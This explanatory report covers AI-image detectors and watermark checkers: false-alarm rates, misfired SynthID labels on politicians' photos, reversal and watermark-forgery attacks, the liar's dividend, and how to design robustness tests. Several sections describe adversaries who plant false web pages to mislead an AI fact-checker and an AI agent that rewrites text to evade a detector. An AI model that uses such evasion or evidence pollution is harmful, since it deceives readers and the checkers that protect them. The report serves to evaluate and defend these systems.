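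Lowering the threshold makes a larger share of the flags wrong. Suppose compression has weakened the traces in the 100 fakes, and the detector catches only 60 of them. The operator lowers the threshold until it catches 90. But the altered fakes now have scores similar to those of many genuine pictures, so the false positive rate rises from 2% to, say, 8%. The detector then flags 792 of the 9,900 genuine pictures, and only about 10% of its flags are right. It catches 30 more fakes, but raises about 20 more false alarms for each one.

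Users can lower the threshold too, by reading a cautious verdict as an accusation. The text detector GPTZero labels essays "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", with low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that the "AI" label had a very low false positive rate, but that the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

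### False positive rates in published tests

Many research detectors wrongly flag more than 2% of unfamiliar photographs. In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), eight detectors had average false positive rates between 3.9% (OmniAID) and 42.1% (Effort) across eight collections. Even OmniAID's rate would produce 388 false alarms among the 9,900 genuine pictures. Rates also varied between collections, with DRCT wrongly flagging 3.4% of the photographs in one and 21.8% in another.

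*REALIS* (2026) reports an average false positive rate of 16% with every threshold set at 0.5. Three detectors stayed below 1%. One of them, AIDE, averaged 13% in WildAIGC-Bench, so a rate measured on one collection may not hold on another. Effort had the second-best F1 on one part of REALIS but wrongly flagged 59% of the genuine pictures there. F1 does not count genuine pictures that a detector correctly passes, so a detector that flags almost everything can still score well.

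The threshold can also go out of date. Von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested twelve detectors on 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web (one slow detector judged only 738). They set each threshold so that the share of missed fakes equalled the share of wrongly flagged genuine pictures. With thresholds set on fakes from an older type of generator, several detectors wrongly flagged at most 11% of the phone photographs. With thresholds set on a collection with recent fakes, the same detectors flagged between 17% and 91%. UnivFD's rate rose from 0.2% to 39.1%.

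These higher rates partly reflect the researchers' choice of a threshold that balances the two kinds of error. No detector had an AUROC above 62.4% on the recent collection, and a detector that can barely tell the two groups apart makes many errors of both kinds at such a threshold. An operator would more likely fix an acceptable false positive rate first. At a rate of 5%, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the recent fakes. Among the 10,000 uploads, that would mean about 495 false alarms and at most 14 correct flags. The researchers used the published versions of the detectors, so retraining on recent generators might have improved these results, as it did in the DailyBench study.

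Von Stryk and Keuper wanted to know whether the AI processing in modern phones makes real photographs look generated. They can't tell from their collection, because only 212 of its 935,399 photographs come from phones released in 2021 or later.

Some false alarms come from software faults. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges five scores from three detectors. When four scores were missing and the fifth indicated that the picture was genuine, the system returned a 99.85% probability that it was AI-generated. The model that merges the scores had been trained only on complete sets of scores. The researchers prevented this error by requiring scores from at least two different detector designs.

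### Commercial detectors on war photographs

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), an audit for NewsGuard, tested five commercial tools on 15 authentic images of the Iran war. The auditors also used AI tools to make two altered versions of each image. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other changed the image's meaning, for example by showing a missile hitting a ship.

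| Tool | Authentic images flagged | Lightly edited images flagged | Heavily altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(The audit gives Hive's last result as nine images out of 15, which is 60%, but also as 73.33%.)

Hive and Sightengine raised no false alarms on the authentic images but missed more of the heavily altered ones, as one would expect from tools with higher thresholds. With only 15 images, a tool that raised no false alarms could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 20%.

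The middle column is harder to interpret because an AI tool had edited those pictures. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the company classes even a light AI filter as manipulation, while Sightengine's founder said that its basic model is meant to detect fully generated or heavily edited images. Both definitions are reasonable, but a user who sees only "AI-generated" can't tell which one the tool uses. AI or Not caught every heavily altered image but also flagged 13 of the 15 lightly edited ones, so its verdict does little to separate a minor edit, such as a blurred background, from a fabrication, such as an invented missile strike.

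### Five politicians' pictures and Google's checker

Watermark checks can also raise false alarms. For several months, Full Fact had been using the media version of Google's SynthID Detector to check pictures posted by British politicians and candidates. When the public version opened in October 2026, it classified five of these pictures as made or edited with Google AI, although they showed no visible sign of this and the people who posted them said they were genuine.

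One picture showed Niamh Salkeld, a Plaid Cymru candidate who later won a seat in the Welsh parliament, holding posters with supporters. Another, from the Scottish National Party councillor Stephen Thompson, showed supporters in a car park. He said he had posted it from his iPhone and hadn't knowingly edited it. The others showed the guide dog of the Liberal Democrat MP Steve Darling, a church event posted by the Labour MP Kirsteen Sullivan, and the Labour MP Nadia Whittome on a tram.

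The media version adds a confidence rating and a heatmap of where it found the watermark. For Thompson's picture, it reported high confidence and highlighted the trees in the background. For the guide dog, it highlighted a patch of grass. Fine natural texture may have resembled the watermark signal by chance, though Google didn't confirm this. Full Fact calls the five cases "likely false positives" rather than certain ones because it couldn't rule out a small AI edit, such as automatic brightening, that the owners didn't know about, though it found no evidence of one.

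Google replied that checking pictures without prior suspicion will occasionally produce a false positive, and that users should consider other evidence too. If the tool wrongly flagged one genuine picture in 1,000, someone who checked 20 genuine pictures a day would see a false alarm about every 50 days. Full Fact did not measure the real rate, and Google says only that such errors are very rare. But this explanation doesn't help a platform, which has to screen uploads without prior suspicion. Google also said that its threshold has to balance false alarms against the need to recognise watermarks weakened by cropping or compression.

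On 15 October Google released an update, brought forward because of Full Fact's findings, and the public tool now answers "Unsure" for all five pictures. In *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's researchers had already listed deciding when a detector should give no verdict as a deployment problem. The new answer is an improvement, but the accompanying message suggests that AI may have made a very small edit or that someone may have tampered with the picture. It doesn't mention that the detector may be wrong. After the update, the tool flagged another picture, which the Sinn Féin MP Órfhlaith Begley had posted from a care home, as made or edited with Google AI. She told Full Fact that it involved no AI.

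Chatbots can add their own errors to a watermark check. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored picture of a crying woman that the White House had posted. Gemini first answered that Google's AI tools had altered it, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI had not made it. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk (2026) found similar contradictions about a single video file.

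Photographers complain about such labels too. Berg (2026), a photojournalist, reported to Google that its detector flagged authentic photographs after ordinary editing in Adobe Lightroom. He warned that careful professional work would attract more suspicion than unedited snapshots. Instagram labelled Alex Marine's photograph of a rock wren "likely made with AI", according to Tampa Bay 28, a Florida television station. When Marine opened the file for the reporter, he found that he had only cropped it. Meta, which owns Instagram, didn't reply when the station asked about the label.

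Meta had a similar problem in 2024, when photographers complained about "Made with AI" labels on their real pictures. One had used Photoshop only to clean up some spots, according to Futurism. Meta said it relied on indicators that other companies' tools put into files. Such a label can mislead people about a photograph even when it is technically correct about the software used.

### Turning a genuine picture into an "AI" one

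An adversary can exploit this gap in a reversal attack on a genuine picture. Young and colleagues describe one in which nothing malfunctions. The adversary uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, such as filling in a small part of the background. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, in both a watermark and signed metadata. The adversary then circulates the altered copy, and a simple checker reports that it was generated or modified by AI.

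The attack works on software because a yes-or-no watermark check gives the same result for a retouched patch of sky and a swapped face. It also works on readers, many of whom will take "AI modified this picture" to mean "this event did not happen". They may then reject the untouched original too, since it looks like the modified version.

An adversary can also discredit a genuine picture by forging a mark on it. Young and colleagues warn that someone who knows or reverse-engineers a watermarking method can add its signal to a picture that never had it. Copying a watermark from one picture to another is difficult but possible, especially with machine learning, and the decoder then finds a valid identification number that belongs to something else. Visible labels are much easier to forge, because anyone can paste an icon onto a picture. An adversary can also leave the original unchanged, generate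 a similar picture with AI, and present a correct "AI-generated" verdict on the imitation as proof that the original is AI-generated too.

A cruder version occurred in April 2024, when unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital. The altered picture then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated, according to Alimardani and Rigot (2026) in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*. It kept circulating even after an investigator traced the original.

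### What Microsoft's proposals would do for genuine pictures

Young and colleagues propose that checkers show which parts of a picture were edited and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. A reader could then see, for example, that AI had changed only a patch of sky. Young and colleagues also recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and that forensic investigators get access to the weaker signals.

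A high-confidence result requires a valid signed record and an exact match between the file and its hash, a number computed from the content that changes when the content does. The record can be attached to the file, or a watermark can point to a stored copy of it. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and databases of known images, and 20 met this standard.

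The table shows how these rules apply to genuine photographs, assuming that the AI tool signs its output, keeps a thumbnail of the original and adds a watermark that survives.

| Genuine photograph | Checker that reads only watermarks | Checker that follows the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by a secure camera, never edited | No watermark | Signed camera record |
| Unsigned, never edited | No watermark | No result |
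| Unsigned, trivial AI edit, file otherwise intact | "AI-generated or modified" | Edited region and thumbnail of the original |
| Unsigned, trivial AI edit, then recompressed | "AI-generated or modified" | No result |
| Unsigned, never edited, watermark detected by mistake | "AI-generated or modified" | No result |

The proposals would remove the false accusation from the last three rows. The five politicians' pictures presumably belong in the last row, since a watermark detected by mistake wouldn't lead to a record that matches the photograph. The proposals would also remove many true results. Social media platforms often recompress pictures, which breaks the exact match, so an AI-generated picture could lose its label because somebody had posted it.

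The proposals help much less with the second row, which covers most existing photographs. Young and colleagues argue that the only trustworthy protection against a false claim of fakery is a digital signature on the original. They also warn that as signed records become common, people may become more sceptical of pictures without them, which could harm people who photograph atrocities without access to such tools. Makers of cameras and phones sold in California won't have to offer buyers the option to add a record until January 2028. Even then, a record made offline on an ordinary device won't be reliable enough for a high-confidence result, because the device's owner may be able to tamper with the software that writes it.

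Some witnesses can't safely record much. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs taken in the Iranian city of Shiraz after security forces attacked protesters in January 2026. The photographs show only blood on the pavement, because raising a phone higher might have revealed the photographer. At checkpoints, guards searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. A record of the time, place and device could support a witness's picture, but it could also identify the witness. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses control the identifying data attached to their evidence.

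For unsigned pictures, independent corroboration can be more useful than a checker. In March 2026 an X user posted heatmaps as evidence that photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran were AI-generated. Experts thought the heatmaps were fabricated, according to *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026). A second photographer's pictures, taken seconds later from another position, confirmed that the scene was real. Erfan Kouchari, who took the disputed photographs, also posted his originals next to the edited versions, though he did not expect this to convince his accusers.

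The fake heatmaps also show a weakness in the proposal to mark where edits occurred. A forger can imitate coloured regions on a picture as easily as a label. A screenshot therefore proves little, and readers should be able to open the result on the checker's own site.

### The liar's dividend

People can also benefit from false alarms they did not cause. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gets from dismissing true evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2018, when they predicted that convincing deepfakes would make such denials more believable.

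*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented reply in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

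In the first and fourth experiments, both replies claiming misinformation increased support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations among participants who had read about the scandal. In the first, about 44% of participants who read the report without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a claim of misinformation. Such claims also worked better than an apology or silence. In another experiment, fact-checking eliminated the gain in support.

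The replies were much less effective against video. Neither increased support in the first experiment, in February 2021. In a November 2022 repeat, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while the appeal to uncertainty still had no significant effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest that greater awareness of deepfakes or the recent elections might explain the change. People now find AI-generated pictures much harder to recognise than they did then, so the old results may understate the dividend for video today. The experiments didn't test what happens when a politician can cite a detector.

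A detector's verdict can help people cast doubt on a photograph, as happened in October 2023. After Hamas attacked Israel, Israeli government accounts posted a picture of what they said was a baby's burnt corpse. When the commentator Ben Shapiro shared it, another user, Jackson Hinkle, replied with a screenshot in which the free detector AI or Not labelled it AI-generated. 404 Media ran the picture through the tool and got the same answer, but four other detectors classed it as real.

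Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI in the picture. The straight edges of a table leg and the shadows were consistent with a real scene, and generators at the time often got such details wrong. His own classifier also judged the picture real. He couldn't say what it showed or when it was taken, so his analysis supported only its authenticity, not the claims others made about it.

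One post that used the screenshot as proof drew more than 21 million views before it came down, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023). The detector's maker changed the verdict to "inconclusive" and explained that the picture had been compressed and identifying details obscured. Its chief executive said the staff had asked themselves whether they were causing more confusion. By then, doubts about the picture had spread.

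The same thing happened in 2026 after false rumours that Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu had died in an Iranian strike. He posted a video of himself in a café, and users responded with a Hive result giving a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues confirmed that the video was genuine by comparing it with other images of the café. They suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and misled the detector. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?*, written for AFP, that other tools reached the opposite conclusion. When tools disagree, people can cite whichever result suits them.

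Many people don't base their judgement on technical evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined reactions to a tweet with an AI-generated recording of Sudan's army chief. Only 10.3% of the comments concerned the use of AI, and people mostly distrusted the recording because its message conflicted with their political views. Such people may use a detector's verdict only to justify a conclusion they have already reached, and a later correction may not change their minds.

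Courts face a related problem. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court might claim that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was an AI voice clone. The claim could help him procedurally even if it never persuaded the judges.

### When operators misuse the service

An operator can do more harm than a user who posts a misleading screenshot, because the operator chooses the threshold, the wording of the label and what happens to flagged posts. A platform could lower the threshold for a critic's account, or a government could press a platform to label reports of police violence as AI-generated.

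Governments have dismissed genuine footage as fake without using a detector. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) reports that Iranian authorities called videos of deaths and injuries "fake", "old" or AI-generated, although independent verification and families' records confirmed them. Actual fakes make such denials easier. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that the opposition broadcaster Iran International shared an AI-generated video of political prisoners being moved to a military base. Iran's judiciary identified the video as fabricated and used it to dismiss other evidence about prisons.

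In these cases, a state denied evidence against it. Global Voices and Alimardani don't report any case in which the operator of a detection service used its labels against critics, and neither do the accounts of the photographs from 2023 and 2026. This doesn't show that such misuse is rare, because outsiders would find it hard to recognise. When Meta doesn't explain a label on a bird photograph, the photographer can't tell whether it came from a classifier, a metadata rule or a person's decision, and a deliberate false label would look the same.

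The risk grows when a label carries a penalty. In March 2026 X said it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of war without saying so. It planned to rely partly on its own detection tools. Alimardani found that X had not explained its technical method or published figures on how often it enforced the rule. A wrongly flagged war reporter could lose income, and nobody outside the company could check whether the errors affected some political groups more than others.

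Operators could reduce the danger by recording which check triggered each label, which threshold applied and whether a person confirmed it. They could show this record to whoever posted the item and let that person appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. They could also publish how many appeals succeed for different languages and regions, and let independent auditors inspect a random sample. An appeal should suspend any penalty while a reviewer looks at the evidence, because a correction after a news event has passed does little to help a reporter.

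Uploaded files can also expose private information. A journalist may submit an unpublished photograph that reveals a source, and phone pictures often record where they were taken. In LAION-Mobile, a collection of photographs from the public web, 41.3% still had valid GPS coordinates. Google's public checker also requires users to log in, which could link a file to a person.

Operators have legitimate reasons to keep uploads, such as investigating errors or retraining a detector. The text detector that Ren and colleagues propose, for example, relies on user submissions to adapt. But a company could also sell the files, use them to train other products or hand them to a government. Neither Full Fact's investigation nor the NewsGuard audit examined what companies do with uploaded files, so neither shows how often this happens.

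Before sending anything sensitive, newsrooms should find out how long a service keeps files, who can see them and whether it uses them for training. A service can lower the privacy risk by deleting files after the check, asking separately for permission to train on them, or running the detector on the user's own computer. Running it there keeps the picture private but may give adversaries a copy of the model. Removing the location data before an upload protects a witness but also removes evidence that might have confirmed the picture, so the newsroom should keep the original in a secure place.

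## What a robustness test would have to include

The experiments in the earlier sections each tested one part of a detection service, usually against one kind of change. Buyers and regulators need to know how a whole service performs when an adversary can choose among many changes and try again after a failure. The strengths and mistakes of those experiments suggest how to build a test that measures this.

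### Describing the adversary

A detector can only be robust against a particular kind of adversary, so a tester starts by writing down what the adversary wants, knows and can do. For the invented Houston post, the adversary wants the service to accept the false caption. They can see whether a post stays up, but not the detector's score. They can try 20 versions of the post and publish 10 web pages, and every version must still tell readers that Houston flooded last night.

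Changing any of these conditions changes what the test measures. An adversary who wants false alarms starts from genuine posts, so a test that contains only fakes can't measure their success. An adversary with a copy of the model could try changes to the picture in private, so a limit of 20 versions would barely restrict them. The caption condition keeps the tester from counting useless successes, such as a rewording that fools the detector but no longer mentions Houston.

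An adversary's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Suppose each version has a 10% chance of getting through. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 got through would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a service that recognises the photograph will probably catch most versions that use it, so the tester has to measure how often the adversary succeeds within, say, one, five and 20 attempts.

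### Collecting genuine and false posts

The posts need to be newer than the training data of every model in the service. A service might combine a forensic detector trained this spring with a language model trained last year, and the test is too easy if either has already learned from the posts. Web search can also make the test too easy. Once fact-checkers have published, the search can find their answer, as it often did for the stand-in fact-checker in the DECEIVE-AFC study. To avoid this, testers can submit posts within hours of their appearance or restrict the search to pages that existed when the posts appeared. A restricted search makes the test repeatable but requires an archive of those pages.

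Testers also have to decide what counts as fake. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 36 detectors, labels a genuine photograph fake if Samsung's phone software has edited part of it with AI. A newsroom might accept the same edit. Each post therefore needs one label for the picture (untouched, lightly edited, substantially altered or generated) and another for the truth of the claim, since an AI-redrawn photograph can have an accurate caption.

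Genuine and generated pictures should show similar subjects and have similar file histories, or the detector may learn differences between the files rather than between the pictures. For example, *BIAS-ID* (2026) used Google's Gemini to describe each genuine photograph and four image generators to produce new pictures from the descriptions. It then checked whether six published detectors reacted to common processing steps, including JPEG and WebP compression at quality levels from 100 down to 10. A buyer can run a simpler version by putting every file, genuine and generated, through the same steps and counting how many verdicts change.

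The genuine pictures should come from people who can supply the camera originals. A few doubtful cases like the five politicians' pictures would spoil a test meant to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. The collection should also include edited press photographs, screenshots and pictures from places with little news coverage, because a service will receive all of them.

### Making altered copies of every post

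Testers need to alter genuine posts as well as false ones. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) shows the problem with altering only the fakes. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity verification company Sumsub, tested six downloadable detectors on more than 500,000 pictures in which software had swapped one person's face for another's, along with genuine pictures from three public collections of faces. They altered only the fakes.

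When Pirogov and Artemev compressed the fakes at JPEG quality 75, the average AUROC of one detector, MAT, rose from 79.7% to 88.1% on pictures from the face-swapping tool SimSwap. They suggest that compression itself led MAT to score pictures as fake. On a social network, where genuine pictures are compressed too, this would produce false alarms. SBI, the best detector on unaltered SimSwap pictures, fell from 95.5% to 38.6% when they shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels, which means it usually rated a shrunken fake as less suspicious than a full-size genuine picture. An adversary could exploit that, but the experiment doesn't show how SBI rates small genuine pictures.

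The study also runs each detector on genuine pictures alone, which is a useful step. Most of the six detectors gave many of these pictures scores close to 1, meaning "fake".

Some alterations change the correct verdict, so the tester has to decide the right one for each altered copy and check that the alteration had the intended effect.

| Alteration | Correct verdict on the copy | Check before the copy counts |
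|---|---|---|
| New, false caption | Misleading | The caption contradicts the picture's known origin |
| Text in a new style | Same as the original | Two people agree that the claim hasn't changed |
| Picture recompressed, resized or cropped | Same as the original | People still understand the picture in the same way |
| Picture redrawn by AI | Picture AI-made, claim as true or false as before | The new picture shows the same kind of scene |
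| False pages planted for the search | Same as the original | The tester records whether the search returned them |

Testers should plant the false pages in a private copy of the search index, because publishing them on the open web could mislead the public. The service's own ranking should then determine whether the search returns them, a step missing from most of the experiments on evidence pollution.

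The test would also have to apply each alteration at several strengths. *REALIS*, a test of 50 image detectors, found that blur and JPEG compression hurt detection more at each higher strength. It also reports how closely the altered pictures resemble the originals at the weakest and strongest settings, which helps readers judge whether an adversary could use a setting without spoiling the picture. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), a research competition, includes more kinds of alteration, 36 in total.

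Applying the five alterations in the table in every possible combination would produce 31 altered versions of each post, even at a single strength. Testing each alteration alone and in pairs takes only 15. The pairs matter because, in the DriftBench study, planted evidence and a redrawn picture together hurt GPT-4o-mini's performance far more than the redrawn picture alone. The tester can leave combinations of three or more to a team of people who attack the service.

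### Adversaries who respond to the defence

A defence often looks strong because the attack used to test it was designed before the defence existed. GLAD, which filters planted passages, wasn't tested against an attacker who knew how it worked. Pangram was tested against an AI agent that could revise its instructions after seeing Pangram's verdicts, and the detector missed most of the disguised abstracts.

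A fair test therefore includes a red team, a group of people who attack the service with permission. The tester explains the defence to them and lets them keep trying until they have used up the budget set in the adversary's description. The operator can then improve the service, and the red team starts again with the same budget. Results from several rounds show whether the improvements stopped the attackers or only delayed them.

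A red team may fail because the service is strong or because the team is weak, so the report should state how long the team worked, what it knew and how many attempts it made. The report should include success rates but not the altered posts or instructions for making them. The operator should receive the findings early enough to respond, as Hive did in the study by Mavali and colleagues.

### Testing the service that people use

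Testers should submit posts through the same page or programming interface that customers use and record what happens to each post. Testing the components separately can miss faults that appear when the service combines them, such as one system's false alarm when most of its scores were missing.

Thresholds can also cause this kind of failure. Deshmukh and colleagues converted the output of all 36 detectors to a score between 0 and 1 and called everything above 0.5 fake. The commercial service TruthScan had an AUROC of 92.3%, so it ranked fakes above genuine pictures very well, but only 28 of the 79 fakes scored above 0.5. Hive had an AUROC of 90.0% and caught 24. Neither flagged any of the 21 genuine pictures, so a lower threshold might have caught many more fakes while flagging few genuine pictures.

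The tester also has to decide how to count answers such as "unsure" or an error message. Deshmukh and colleagues leave them out of the accuracy figures and report the share of pictures that received a verdict, which is a reasonable way to compare detectors. But "unsure" may be a success for an adversary who wants a fake to stay online, so the test should also record whether the post stayed up, received a label or went to a reviewer. Since chatbots can give contradictory answers about the same picture, the tester should submit each post several times.

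Human reviewers should see fake and genuine posts in realistic proportions. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of a platform's 293 flags were false alarms. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take almost 15 hours. Reviewers who know how often the flags are wrong may start to dismiss correct ones, and a test with equal numbers of fake and genuine posts would not reveal this. Some flags should come with wrong explanations, so the tester can see how often reviewers reject them.

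The wording of a label needs a separate test with ordinary readers. Testers can show one group a photograph with the label "modified with AI" and another group the same photograph with a note that AI changed only the sky, then ask both groups whether the pictured event happened. A technically accurate label fails this test if it leads many people to disbelieve a real event.

### Fixing the false positive rate before counting catches

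An operator can catch more fakes by accepting more false alarms, so testers should fix the false positive rate first and then compare detection rates. For a rate of 0.1%, they could score 10,000 genuine posts and set the threshold so that it flags only the ten highest. They would then apply that threshold to a separate set of genuine and false posts and report the share of each that it flags.

The threshold should stay the same for every altered copy. Resetting it for each alteration would make the service look better than it is, because an operator doesn't know which uploads an adversary has altered. The report should also give the false-alarm rate on genuine pictures before and after compression, since compression may raise or lower it.

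A low false positive rate takes a large sample to establish. Suppose a tester submits n independent genuine posts to a service whose false positive rate is p. The chance of seeing no false alarm is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A service with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ chance, or just under 5%, of getting through 3,000 genuine posts without a false alarm, and a service with a higher rate has a smaller chance. If a service raises no false alarms on the 3,000 posts, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.1%. When a test produces no false alarms, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of posts.

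| Genuine items, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top row shows the number of genuine pictures in VendorBench-100. TruthScan and Hive flagged none of them, but the true rate at which each detector wrongly flags genuine pictures could still be as high as about one in eight.

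A good service can fail a test with exactly 3,000 posts. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms. With one false alarm, the tester would need about 4,700 posts in total to make the same claim. It is better to plan for a larger sample and decide beforehand how many false alarms are acceptable.

The calculation assumes that the posts are independent. Five altered copies of each of 600 photographs are not 3,000 independent items, because a detector that misjudges one copy will often misjudge the others. REALIS therefore groups all versions of a picture when it calculates its margins of error. Frames from a single photographer's burst should be grouped in the same way.

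A tester needs this sample size for every group for which they want to claim a low rate. Suppose a service wrongly flags 45 of 9,000 genuine posts in English (0.5%) and 80 of 1,000 in Amharic (8%). The overall rate is only 1.25%, but genuine posts in Amharic are flagged 16 times as often as those in English. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% in each of ten languages would take about 30,000 genuine posts, with no false alarms. Genuine posts are fairly cheap to collect, but confirming that they are genuine takes work. A tester with less money can accept a higher limit for smaller languages, as long as the report gives the number of posts behind each figure.

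### Worst-case accuracy

Average accuracy can hide weaknesses that an adversary would find. Suppose a detector judges 100 posts under each of four alterations: recompression, cropping, a reworded caption and a planted web page. It judges about 90 correctly each time, so its average accuracy is about 90%.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that the detector judges correctly under every tested alteration:

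worst-case accuracy = (posts judged correctly under all the alterations) / (all posts)

Worst-case accuracy depends on which posts the detector gets wrong. If it misjudges the same ten posts each time, worst-case accuracy is 90%. If each alteration causes errors on a different ten posts, 40 posts are wrong at least once, and worst-case accuracy is only 60%. If the errors are independent, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A buyer can't tell which case applies from the four separate accuracies, so the tester has to keep the verdict on every version of every post. The *MANTIS* study did this for its three kinds of rewriting.

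Other researchers use "worst case" differently. *SimLBR* (2026), which introduces a detector of generated pictures, reports the lowest accuracy across all the image generators it tested. That helps in judging how a detector might perform on a new generator, though a future one could be harder than any in the test. In the example above, the same measure would give 90% whether the adversary could fool the detector on ten posts or 40.

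A robustness test would have to report worst-case results separately for fake and genuine posts, because a detector that flags everything catches every fake under every alteration. For genuine posts, the worst-case figure is the share that the detector flags under at least one alteration. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts under each of four alterations, an adversary who wants false alarms may be able to discredit up to 4% of them.

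Worst-case accuracy can't rise as testers add alterations, so two services' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same ones. A seller could raise its score by choosing a few mild alterations. Worst-case accuracy is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where most people who upload a picture aren't trying to fool anyone. A platform that mainly wants to label ordinary AI pictures can reasonably give more weight to average accuracy after normal compression and cropping, while a newsroom checking a picture during a war should care more about the worst case.

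### What existing tests leave out

VendorBench-100 comes closest to what a buyer would want to know, because it compares five commercial services, seven vision-language models and 24 downloadable detectors on the same pictures. Its 79 fakes include swapped faces, stills from AI video and local AI edits, and the file names don't reveal which pictures are fake. But the 100 pictures have no captions, and no detector judged both an original and an altered copy. Each detector ran only once, and 78 of the pictures are at most 256 pixels on the longer side, far smaller than a phone photograph.

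With 79 fakes in 100 pictures, a detector that flags everything is right 79% of the time and has an F1 of 88%. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for such a detector:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of fakes the detector flagged, TN is the number of genuine pictures it didn't flag, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of missed fakes. The vision-language model GLM-5.2 flagged 71 of the 79 fakes and all 21 genuine pictures. Its accuracy was 71%, but its MCC was −0.15, because it flagged a larger share of the genuine pictures than of the fakes.

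Neural Defend had the highest MCC, 0.88. It caught 99% of the fakes it judged and wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine pictures. Deshmukh and colleagues write that only Neural Defend and the runner-up, Reality Defender, could plausibly work without human review, but that conclusion doesn't hold for a platform where fakes are rare. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 uploads were fake, Neural Defend would flag about 99 fakes and 1,400 genuine pictures, so only one flag in 15 would be right. With so few genuine pictures in the test, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

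Other tests cover some of these gaps but leave different ones.

| Test | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Commercial services, vision-language models and downloadable detectors on the same pictures | Captions, altered copies, a large set of genuine pictures |
| Pirogov and Artemev | More than 500,000 swapped faces, with compression, shrinking and AI enhancement | Altered genuine pictures, captions, commercial services |
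| *REALIS* | 50 image detectors, with alterations at rising strength | Captions and web evidence |
| *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* | 36 kinds of image alteration | Captions and web evidence |
| DriftBench | Pictures, captions and web evidence, including planted evidence | Forensic detectors, watermark checks, adversaries who try again |
| *MANTIS* | Three kinds of rewriting, with a worst-case result | Pictures and web evidence |
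| Mavali and colleagues' study | Calculated pixel changes, followed by compression | Captions and web evidence |

A buyer can't combine these results into one estimate because the tests use different posts, detectors and thresholds. A service might pass the picture tests and the text test but still fail on a post where both the picture and the text have been altered.

### The EU Code of Practice

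Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-made. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The law also applies to companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use there, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026).

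The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these requirements. The European Commission announced the final version of the voluntary code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote it, with one section for providers of AI systems and another for deployers, the organisations that use them (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). By 18 November, 103 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed the section for providers (European Commission, 2026).

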